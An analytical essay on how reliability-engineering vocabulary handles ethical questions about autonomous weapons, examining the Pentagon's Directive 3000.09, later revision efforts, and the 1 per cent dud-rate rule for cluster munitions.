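# How Reliability Engineering Vocabulary Absorbs or Hides Ethical Questions About Autonomy

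## Reliability terms and the ethical questions they meet

Reliability engineering estimates how often things break and tries to make them break less often. It developed after the Second World War around military electronics, aircraft and nuclear power. Armed forces and their suppliers now use its terms, such as failure rate, test coverage and airworthiness, throughout the documents that describe their autonomous machines. These machines work out their own course of action, including in situations their makers did not foresee. Some of them are weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike.

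People who write requirements for autonomous systems run into moral questions, and they usually have to answer them in engineering terms because a contractor cannot build to anything vaguer. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, observe that every technique for showing that an autonomous system deserves trust, from formal proof to field trials, needs a specification first. Britain's Highway Code tells an overtaking driver to return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A learner picks up the meaning from an instructor, but a machine needs something closer to a distance in metres, which somebody has to choose.

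### What a reliability figure states

Adams's short NASA guide, *Reliability*, defines reliability as the probability that an item will perform its intended function without failures for a given time under given conditions. The *Reliability* entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia defines it in nearly the same words, as the probability of "performing as required" over an interval.

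Adams describes an aircraft's radio-navigation set with a reliability of 0.9991 for the next ten hours of flight, meaning a nine in 10,000 chance that it will not work as specified in its requirements document. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, reliability over t hours is R(t) = e^(−λt). The navigation set's λ is then about 0.00009, or one failure in roughly 11,000 hours.

An average alone can mislead. Adams imagines two manufacturers who both advertise a mean life of 100 hours. Manufacturer A's product fails at a constant rate, so its reliability over a ten-hour mission is e^(−0.1), or 0.905. Manufacturer B's failures cluster around 100 hours in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours, so its product's reliability over the same mission is 0.988. A buyer who sees only the mean cannot tell that A's product fails on about one mission in ten and B's on about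 one in eighty.

The other basic terms are easier to learn from a single example. Suppose an army orders a drone that finds and strikes enemy trucks on its own.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | Failures per hour, flight or other unit of use | Three navigation faults in 30,000 flying hours make a rate of one per 10,000 hours. |
| Mean time between failures | Average operating time from one failure to the next | For the same drone it is 10,000 hours. |
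| Verification | Checking that a system meets its specification | Engineers confirm that the drone flies home when it loses its radio link, as the specification demands. |
| Validation | Checking that the specification suits the real need | Commanders notice that the way home crosses a crowded town, so the specification needs changing. |
| Developmental testing | Trials during design, to find faults and check progress | The maker flies the drone over a range and corrects its truck detector. |
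| Operational testing | Trials in realistic conditions with ordinary users, to judge fitness for service | Soldiers use it at night, in rain, against decoys. |
| Test coverage | The share of a defined set of conditions, states or scenarios that testing has exercised | Trials in 40 of 50 listed mixes of terrain and weather give 80 per cent. |
| Airworthiness | An authority's finding that an aircraft is fit for safe flight in its approved configuration and limits | The authority clears the drone to fly with two missiles below 3,000 metres. |
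| Assurance case (safety case) | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use | The maker argues from trials, simulations and design records that the drone is fit for use in open desert. |

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, separates verification ("did we build the thing right?") from validation ("did we build the right thing?"), so a system can pass verification and still fail validation.

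### Six places where somebody has to choose

None of these quantities has a value until people have settled six matters, and only some of the six look technical.

The first term is the required function. According to Adams, the customer has to define it, along with the operating conditions, and people may disagree about whether the same result is a success or a failure. "Strike trucks", "strike trucks carrying ammunition" and "strike trucks when no civilians are near" are different functions, and the same hundred flights will have a different number of failures under each.

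Stated conditions can also keep a harm from being counted as a failure. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody says the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. By the same logic, if the drone's requirement assumes open desert, a strike on a bus in a town may not count as a failure.

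Leveson defines a failure as always a failure to meet some requirement, so where no requirement exists, written or assumed, any behaviour is acceptable and nothing can fail. The next section covers the Pentagon's own definition of failure for autonomous weapons. Engineers also classify failures by who is responsible for them. A US military reliability handbook on the website of NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, defines "chargeable" as within the responsibility of a given organisation, so a contractor may have to answer for some failures and not for others.

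Somebody must also set the acceptable fault rate. Dstl treats risk as likelihood combined with consequence, and adds exposure, which is how many systems operate and for how long. Even at a rate of one fatal fault per million flying hours, a fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would average one fatal fault a year.

The required confidence level is a separate choice from the required rate. Adams's guide gives an estimated reliability of 0.949, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.899 to 0.983, and a cautious buyer would plan on the lower end. The interval covers uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not the chance that the model is wrong. Greater confidence requires more evidence, which Dstl acknowledges costs money.

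The last question is whose losses count. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Pentagon, Tate (2021) insists that an assurance argument name the people whose trust it is meant to earn. Tate expects a safety regulator to tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer or a manufacturer would. For military systems, the paper discusses the needs of the commander, the operator, Congress and the public. That list leaves out the people underneath the drone, whose deaths count as failures only if someone on the list has written them into the requirement.

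### Reliable is not the same as safe

In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson complains that engineers learn to treat reliability and safety as the same thing. This made sense for older electromechanical machines, which their makers could test exhaustively, unlike systems that use software. Testing let the makers remove the design errors, which left broken components and operator error as the causes of accidents.

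Leveson's best-known case of reliability without safety is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as was normal. The software, following its requirements, interpreted these signals as touchdown and shut off the engines. The craft crashed, although neither the legs nor the software had malfunctioned. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, such as a chemical plant that dependably makes its product while leaking toxins over the neighbourhood. A fail-safe machine can be safe without being reliable. It may break down often and hurt nobody, because its designers made sure that it fails into a harmless state.

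The two properties can also conflict. Leveson points out that the best protections against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

A very low predicted failure rate does not make a system safe. In lecture slides, Leveson recalls that models predicted one thermal problem in the Boeing 787's batteries per 10 million flight hours, but two batteries overheated within two weeks in 2013. One unit was supposed to blow smoke out of the aircraft, but another shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, when it detected low battery voltage. The software met all its requirements, which were themselves unsafe.

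Safety is therefore the wider term, but it does not cover planned harm. Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, so a strike that kills the person the commander meant to kill is not an accident, even if it was wrong.

### The ethical questions

Five questions recur when people argue about autonomous weapons, and the risk and responsibility questions arise for civilian machines as well.

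- **May a machine decide to kill?** In the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the loss of human agency in decisions to use force is one of three linked concerns that could perhaps rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people.
- **Can an attack respect distinction and proportionality?** Distinction, in the law of war, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive against the military advantage. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* presents such rules as calling for value judgements about a particular situation, which numbers and technical indicators cannot replace. Peter Maurer, as president of the ICRC, asked how injured soldiers will be spared when no human is there to recognise that they are out of the fight.
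- **How much risk is acceptable, and who consents to it?** An airline passenger accepts some risk by boarding. A farmer under a drone's flight path accepts nothing.
- **Who answers for the harm?** Dstl concedes that when a system causes harm its human overseer did not intend, moral and legal responsibility becomes more difficult to trace.
- **Does the manner of killing offend human dignity?** The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* contains the claim that handing life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the dignity of the people on the receiving end, apart from any effect on how many of them die.

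### Absorbed, hidden and omitted questions

An engineering term *absorbs* one of these questions if it includes an answer that readers can find and dispute. It *hides* the question if it includes an answer but readers can't see who gave it or why. The question is *omitted* if no failure rate, coverage figure or certificate addresses it.

Whether a document absorbs, hides or omits a moral question can be tested by considering what a reader who disagrees with the authors about it would want to change. Suppose the drone's requirement allows one strike in 200 to hit something other than an enemy truck. A reader who thinks this is too many will ask for one in 2,000, so the figure contains the question of acceptable error. That question is absorbed if the document names the office that chose the figure and gives a reason, such as the record of human pilots, and hidden if the figure just appears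 in a table of performance parameters. A reader who believes no machine should choose whom to kill will find no number to correct, because the document omits that question.

Ethical questions can be hidden without bad faith. Someone may have copied the figure from an older aircraft's specification, or a classified annex may show the choice only to the programme office. Autonomy can also hide these questions. Dstl explains that engineers of a traditional system derive precise low-level requirements from a clear statement of intent, whereas an autonomous system's requirements may be vague and partly replaced by training data. In that case, whoever labelled the pictures of trucks helped decide what the drone may attack, probably without knowing it.

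The sorting also depends partly on the reader's ethics. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths will say that a low enough error rate settles whether the machine may choose, and will find fewer omissions than the ICRC does.

### Cohn and Porter on technical language

Carol Cohn studied a related technical language long before autonomous weapons became a policy subject. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) reports on a summer workshop and then a year she spent among American nuclear strategists. When she asked questions in plain English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. They talked at length once she used their jargon, but she could no longer say what worried her. The word "peace" was not part of the jargon, and the nearest term, "strategic stability", referred to a balance of weapons. She found that she could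 go for days without thinking about the people the weapons would burn.

Cohn attributed this more to the theory's reference point, which is weapons, than to its euphemisms. In one arms-control scenario, an attacker uses two warheads on each enemy silo and so "ends up worse off" than the country it has devastated, because the analyst is counting missiles. The strategists regarded moral questions as separate and outside their expertise, rather than invalid, so the questions were left out without anyone deciding to omit them.

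Her evidence is one observer's testimony about one community, and part of it applies poorly to reliability engineering. By her account, nuclear strategists judged their models by internal logic, whereas engineers have to check a failure rate against flights and trials. Her question about the reference point applies much better, because it concerns whose losses count.

The best general argument for the engineering vocabulary comes from the historian of science Theodore Porter. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that officials calculate by fixed rules when outsiders will not accept their judgement. He attributes the spread of numbers in public life to this distrust, whereas the usual explanation is the prestige of science. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways under a patronage system. A 1936 law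 required the benefits of each flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways then used congressional hearings to make the Corps explain its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates. On California's Kings River, the Corps and a rival agency computed benefits by different methods and reached contradictory results. Their fight lasted more than a decade, and pressure for uniform methods followed.

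Rules of this kind also protect people without connections. In an interview in *The Greatest Number*, Porter and Florin discuss a welfare office whose staff hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Porter expects the staff to favour people close to them over anyone who seems different. A published failure rate for a weapon protects outsiders in the same way, because a legislator or a journalist can challenge it, which is hard to do with a general's assurance that the officers in charge are careful.

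Porter thinks that judgement persists under the rules. Accountants, he writes, perform many "surreptitious acts of judgment" behind what looks like routine computation. The railways and utilities won few of their disputes with the Corps, but they could challenge it because it had to state its assumptions in public. Porter's argument therefore gives much more support to a failure rate when the choices behind it are disclosed than when nobody can find them.

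## How the US weapons autonomy directive defines failure

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is public, so anyone can check how many of its choices are open to dispute. The department issued it in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty restricting such weapons, says the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. According to Lawfare, it prohibits no type of weapon and only sets out when a highly autonomous one needs an extra round of review. Many people inside and outside the Pentagon have mistaken it for a ban. The directive covers armed systems from design to use, but not mines, cyber tools or unarmed drones, and it does not bind the CIA.

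One stated purpose of the current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is, roughly, the use of force against someone or something that nobody in command meant to attack. US policy therefore treats killing the wrong people, the most common fear about these weapons, as a kind of failure.

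### What counts as a failure

The glossary defines failure as an "actual or perceived" loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The listed causes include coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

The directive's definition of failure covers much more than breakdowns. If the enemy fools the truck-hunting drone with a decoy, the drone has failed even though every part of it worked. Because the definition says "intended or designed," a contractor also cannot deny a failure by showing that the system met its specification. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, followed its requirements but did not perform as anyone intended, so it failed by the Pentagon's definition.

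The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) has nearly the same definition as the 2023 version but stops after the list of causes. The 2023 version adds a sentence explaining that "minimizing" means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, comments that zero failures is not expected.

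There is a sound engineering reason for the new sentence, because a requirement to "minimise" unintended engagements, taken literally, is best met by a useless weapon that never fires. If the drone attacks n targets and each attack has a probability p of being unintended, the expected number of unintended engagements is np, which is zero when n is zero. The new sentence rules out that solution, so the designers have to reduce p, and somebody has to decide how large np may be. If p is one in 200, a campaign of 400 strikes will produce two unintended engagements on average, and those two have to count as "acceptable".

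Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be the right answer for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The glossary entry rules this out for every weapon, at least as a way of minimising failure. It does so openly, in a sentence Human Rights Watch could find and dispute, so in this report's terms the directive absorbs the question.

The directive contains no figure for the acceptable level of failure. It has the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", a new duty that Scharre expects to help settle how safe a weapon must be to win approval. Until somebody publishes a threshold, the level the Pentagon accepts stays hidden. A reader who thinks it tolerates too many wrongful deaths knows which office to ask, but has no number or rationale to dispute.

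The 2023 directive also changed what testing has to achieve. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the new phrase, which never appeared in the original. The new wording is more realistic, since no finite set of trials can ensure how a weapon will function on a battlefield. But "sufficient" leaves the confidence level unspecified, just as "acceptable" leaves the failure rate unspecified.

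Other edits made the rules stricter. The 2012 criteria for senior approval required a design that minimised the probability "or" consequences of failures, and the 2023 criteria require it to minimise both. Weapons must now keep their engagements within the geographic area, as well as the timeframe, that commanders and operators intend. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits in time and space.

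### Two definitions of an unintended engagement

The definition of an unintended engagement matters more than the definition of failure, because the department has promised to reduce unintended engagements. The drafters changed two phrases in the definition of an unintended engagement.

| Part of the definition | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link between the force and its victims | Force "resulting in damage to persons or objects" | Force "against persons or objects" |
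| Whose intention counts | "human operators" | "commanders or operators" |
| Collateral damage | Includes "unacceptable levels", beyond those consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent | No change |

Human Rights Watch objects to the first change. It reads the old wording as covering any unintended harm, and the new wording as covering only force aimed at an unintended target. The policy would then be meant to prevent weapons from targeting civilians, but not from harming them by damaging civilian infrastructure. At a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, a Pentagon official said the department had instead wanted to broaden the term to include anything the weapon targeted that it was not supposed to target.

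Each side is right about some cases. If the drone fires at a school bus and misses, causing no injury or damage, the 2023 wording counts this as an unintended engagement but the 2012 wording does not. The newer wording is better here because engineers can learn about a fault from a near miss before it kills anyone. If the drone hits the right truck but the blast cuts a village's water pipe, the opening words of the 2012 definition cover the damage to the pipe, while those of the 2023 definition probably do not.

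Human Rights Watch's objection gives too little weight to the collateral damage clause, which remains after the rewrite. A strike that cuts off the water still falls under the definition if the loss of water does more harm than the law of war or the rules of engagement allow. The new wording excludes only incidental harm that those rules permit. The villagers still suffer that harm, but a programme office now has less reason to record it.

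The second change adds the commander, whose intention may differ from the operator's. The glossary has no rule for a strike that only one of them intended.

### Strikes that go as intended

Both versions start from what someone meant to attack. If the commander meant to attack a certain person and the weapon did so, the engagement counts as intended, whatever else was wrong with it.

Suppose a commander sets the drone to hunt ambulances and it destroys three. The directive does not permit the order, because a separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war. But killing the three crews does not count as a failure under the directive's definition, because the drone performed as intended, so its failure rate does not change. A lawful strike on a soldier whom the unit could easily have captured does not count as a failure either. The definition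 also leaves out the ICRC's objection to machines choosing human targets, which applies equally when the machine chooses the same person its commander would have chosen.

Proportionality is a partial exception. Bystanders are never the intended targets, and the collateral damage clause refers to the law of war, so a strike that kills too many of them is an unintended engagement even if the drone hit the intended truck. The failure vocabulary therefore includes one of the five ethical questions, as a "level" of damage, but someone still has to judge what level would be excessive for each strike.

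Mistaken identity is harder to classify. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces early in the war in Iran mistakenly struck a girls' school after reportedly outdated data had labelled it a military facility. NOTUS does not report that the weapon was autonomous, but an autonomous one would raise the same problem. The commanders intended to hit that building but did not intend to hit a school, and the glossary does not specify which description determines whether the engagement was intended. A tester who examines only the weapon would probably score the strike as a success.

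### Human judgment and legal review

Several of the directive's requirements do not specify a failure rate. The best known is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The 2023 drafters kept this phrase. Scharre calls it a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks and thinks changing it would have been very significant.

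People regularly misread the directive as requiring a human to approve each shot. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further input from an operator once activated, and it explains how to get such a weapon approved. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and think tanks keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist.

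The directive leaves open what the phrase does require, and the US government has defended this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that the US Mission to the United Nations described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. This defence has some merit. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to react faster than any sailor can, and it fires at objects over open water. A drone looking for trucks near a town has more time but can go wrong in more ways, and a rule strict enough for the drone would keep the ship's gun from firing in time.

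Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of human judgment is, or makes clear who determines it. The argument that the appropriate level depends on context addresses only the first complaint. A standard can vary with circumstances and still specify who applies it. For example, when drivers must keep to a speed "appropriate to conditions", a court can decide afterwards whether they did. The directive names three senior officials who must check that a weapon allows appropriate judgment, but only for weapons that need senior approval.

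Tan interprets the appropriate level of human judgment as the result of a "context-dependent calculation of risk" based on the weapon's function, the time available, the environment and the ways the weapon might fail. If officials apply the phrase this way, a very reliable weapon will need less human judgment, and the requirement will become another reliability question. People who object to machines choosing whom to kill would reject this reasoning, because their objection applies however reliable the weapon is.

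Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control", which it thinks covers both judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. The 2023 drafters removed several uses of the word, including a reference to failures that cause "loss of control of the system". A Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The text still covers the risk of hijacking, but now refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system".

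The other major requirement outside the failure vocabulary is legal review, in which lawyers must examine whether a weapon is consistent with all applicable domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Their approval covers the weapon and its expected use, so it cannot settle whether a later strike is lawful.

### Senior approval, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

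Before development, the three officials check seven things: human judgment, limits on time and area, risks to non-targets, design against failures, plans for testing reliability, the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review. Since reliability is only one part of this list, they could turn down a weapon that never malfunctions. This is the best reply to the charge that the directive reduces ethics to failure rates. Scharre calls the item on non-targets an important addition, because much of the concern about these weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. But even for that item, the officials judge whether the design handles the risk in line with "commander and operator intent".

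Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, if they fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
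- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions grew in 2023. Before then, an exempt defensive weapon had to be on a crewed base or vehicle, where, as Scharre points out, somebody could manually shut it down if it malfunctioned. The department can now put a supervised air-defence system on an uncrewed ship without special approval. The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from starting to choose their own targets if they lost their radio link. The 2023 text drops that rule and instead denies the semi-autonomous exemption to any weapon with a mode meant for autonomous operation.

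Gubrud (2015) argued that the semi-autonomous category mattered more than the review. Any weapon that fits the category is in effect approved, even if its makers intend it to kill people. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator selected the target, so the amount of scrutiny it receives depends on what "selected" means.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 directive, the officials responsible for the review had to request a waiver jointly, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of them can request a waiver, and the directive no longer excludes legal review from it. A waiver would probably not eliminate legal review altogether, because another part of the directive requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense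 Directive 3000.09*, a section of Congress's fiscal 2026 defence act, amends the US Code to require notice of these waivers.

It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. Before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop, in *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, that no part of the department had triggered the full process. At the January 2023 briefing, the Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. The public record is therefore thinnest for the requirements that go beyond reliability.

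Horowitz offers a more innocent explanation in War on the Rocks. While campaigners imagined a secret stockpile of killer robots, many people inside the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden, so they would not have submitted one for approval. Their misunderstanding was one reason for rewriting the directive.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, although it could have revised the text privately.

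The memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Unlike the standard engineering definition, it includes no probability or length of time, so nobody could use it to calculate a reliability figure. The memorandum is more specific about whose requirements count. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The definition of intended function would then exclude a supplier's view of what its product should refuse to do.

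Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later (Gallego, 2026). He warned against a rapid rewrite and asked what the department would do to limit the risks if it compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. His office lists questions about friendly fire, civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether allies had been briefed. These questions expand the group of people whose losses count.

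Much of the argument since June has been about what the directive's terms cover. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify "specific target group", which determines whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks and rules out a general class, such as one model of tank. In Tan's hypothetical, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. If it may, and it destroys a tank that was never in the formation, it is also unclear whether the commander intended that engagement. The ambiguity affects both how much scrutiny the weapon receives and how many failures are counted.

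*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the directive's revision will matter only if it updates the definition of "autonomous weapon system." That definition depends on the human's role in targeting, but people still read it as describing a drone or missile, a reading that CSIS thinks no longer fits how wars are fought.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, take a different view in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in October. They consider autonomy a matter of degree, and they separate the use of a weapon from the earlier stage at which commanders choose targets, sometimes with software that recommends them. Such software is not a weapon system, they write, because humans decide whether to act on its advice.

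The directive reasonably applies only to weapons, but this leaves an uncomfortable gap in its definition of failure. Once a commander approves a target that software recommended, the target counts as intended and the weapon that destroys it has worked, so an error in the recommendation never enters the weapon's failure rate. As militaries hand more of the targeting process to AI, that rate will cover a smaller share of the ways a machine can help kill the wrong people.

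### The Senate draft and the new command

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of target selection data and logic.

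The Arms Control Association presents these features as an attempt to elaborate the principle of human judgment, while NOTUS reports that the bill does not detail what that judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair. An inspector can check whether a weapon has an off switch and keeps a log, but the operator of a weapon with both could still approve everything without thinking.

The draft also sets criteria for testing and creates a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An operational test office that faces a deep budget cut would apply the criteria. The repository would improve on the directive because outsiders could compare a record of what went wrong with the "acceptable" level. However, it is unclear whether the repository would include a strike that went as intended but should never have happened.

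The committee's draft prohibits the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For this one kind of decision, the committee did not use the language of acceptable risk, so no failure rate, however low, would make such use permissible.

Horowitz and Kahn criticise the draft bill for dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation", although Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could usefully write into law that humans are central to decisions to use force. The bill was still a Senate draft, not law, when they wrote in mid-October.

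The Pentagon is preparing to field these weapons in much larger numbers. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, and the Senate committee's draft also calls for a command for robotics and autonomous systems. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

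According to the memo, the command's approved mission is rapidly building cost-effective uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. The directive's glossary requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". A command that must produce cheap weapons quickly will have reason to argue for a higher acceptable level, and the directive gives the people on the ground no part in that argument.

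## Failure rates and accuracy figures in weapons policy

The autonomy directive contains no figure for an acceptable failure rate, but the Pentagon published one for cluster munitions. These weapons open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets land without exploding and may kill a farmer or a child years later. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from 2019 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded.

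A dud is a failure in the ordinary engineering sense because a bomblet's required function is to explode. Soldiers who want a target destroyed and villagers who want safe fields both prefer fewer duds, so the dud rate could be a useful measure for both groups. But by this definition, a bomblet that explodes beside a villager during the attack has also worked as required.

### The 1 per cent rule for cluster munitions

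According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, Defense Secretary William Cohen ruled in 2001 that all US submunitions produced from 2005 must fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Robert Gates, who signed the 2008 cluster bomb policy, extended the limit to weapons already in storage. The Defense Department's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) presented the standard as protection for civilians, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) describes it as "unwaiverable".

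The limit on use never took effect because Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy in November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region, may now approve weapons with failure rates above 1 per cent in extreme situations. The military will keep its old stock until it has enough better weapons, and the policy sets no deadline for this. New purchases must either meet the 1 per cent standard or have "advanced features to minimize the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

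In Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*, a Pentagon spokesperson defends the change by saying that giving up the existing stock would risk "much greater military and civilian casualties". Shanahan's memorandum adds that cluster munitions may cause less collateral damage than single-warhead weapons alone. The Pentagon dropped a limit meant to save civilians partly because, it said, keeping the limit risked killing more of them. That could be true, but judging it requires weighing deaths from duds against deaths from a longer or bloodier battle, and a dud rate helps estimate only the deaths from duds.

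It is also unclear why the limit was 1 per cent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) cites the suspicion of Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Landmine Action, that producers and users chose it as the lowest rate they could reasonably achieve in tests, without considering how it related to civilian harm. If Moyes is right, the rule absorbs the question of how many duds are too many, since anyone can find the figure and the official who signed it, but it hides the reason for the figure.

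The rule also limits the wrong quantity from a villager's point of view. The number of duds on the ground is

duds = shells fired × bomblets per shell × dud rate,

and the rule restricts only the last term. King and colleagues cite an estimate that Israel fired about four million bomblets into south Lebanon in 2006. Had only 1 per cent failed, about 40,000 duds would have remained. The new preface to Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007), which the organisation reissued in September 2025, compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. With the same 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles of the first kind leave 50 duds and 500 of the second leave 47,500.

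Congress applied the 1 per cent figure to exports as well, prohibiting the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a higher failure rate (Senator Welch, *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, 2026). *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014) specifies that this limit applies "across the range of intended operational environments", so a good result on one convenient test range should not be enough. President Biden nevertheless used a waiver to send cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023. The Pentagon put their dud rate at 2.35 per cent or less. Norwegian People's Aid, which has cleared the same types of bomblet, estimates at least 20 per cent from that experience in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*.

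### The treaty without a dud rate

Other governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions while the Pentagon prepared its rule. Some wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, a second device meant to set off the bomblet if the main fuze fails. Others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1 per cent. Negotiators agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008, three weeks before Gates signed his policy. It contains neither exemption and bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapons. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member state to leave the convention. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2026) counts 112 remaining member states.

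The Convention exempts some weapons based on their design. A weapon falls outside the ban if it has all five of these characteristics: it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each one weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target object, has an electronic self-destruct mechanism, and has an electronic self-deactivating feature. The limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms may be as arbitrary as a 1 per cent failure rate, but an inspector can check most of the list by examining the weapon and its drawings, so no government has to trust another's account of its test results.

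The exemption's stated purpose is to avoid both indiscriminate area effects and the risks from duds. In 2025, the Coalition recorded 946 casualties from cluster munition attacks and 117 from remnants, so bomblets that never failed would have prevented about one casualty in nine. But The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that unexploded remnants caused three-quarters of the more than 24,800 casualties recorded since the 1960s. A dud limit therefore matters in the years after a war but does almost nothing to protect people during an attack.

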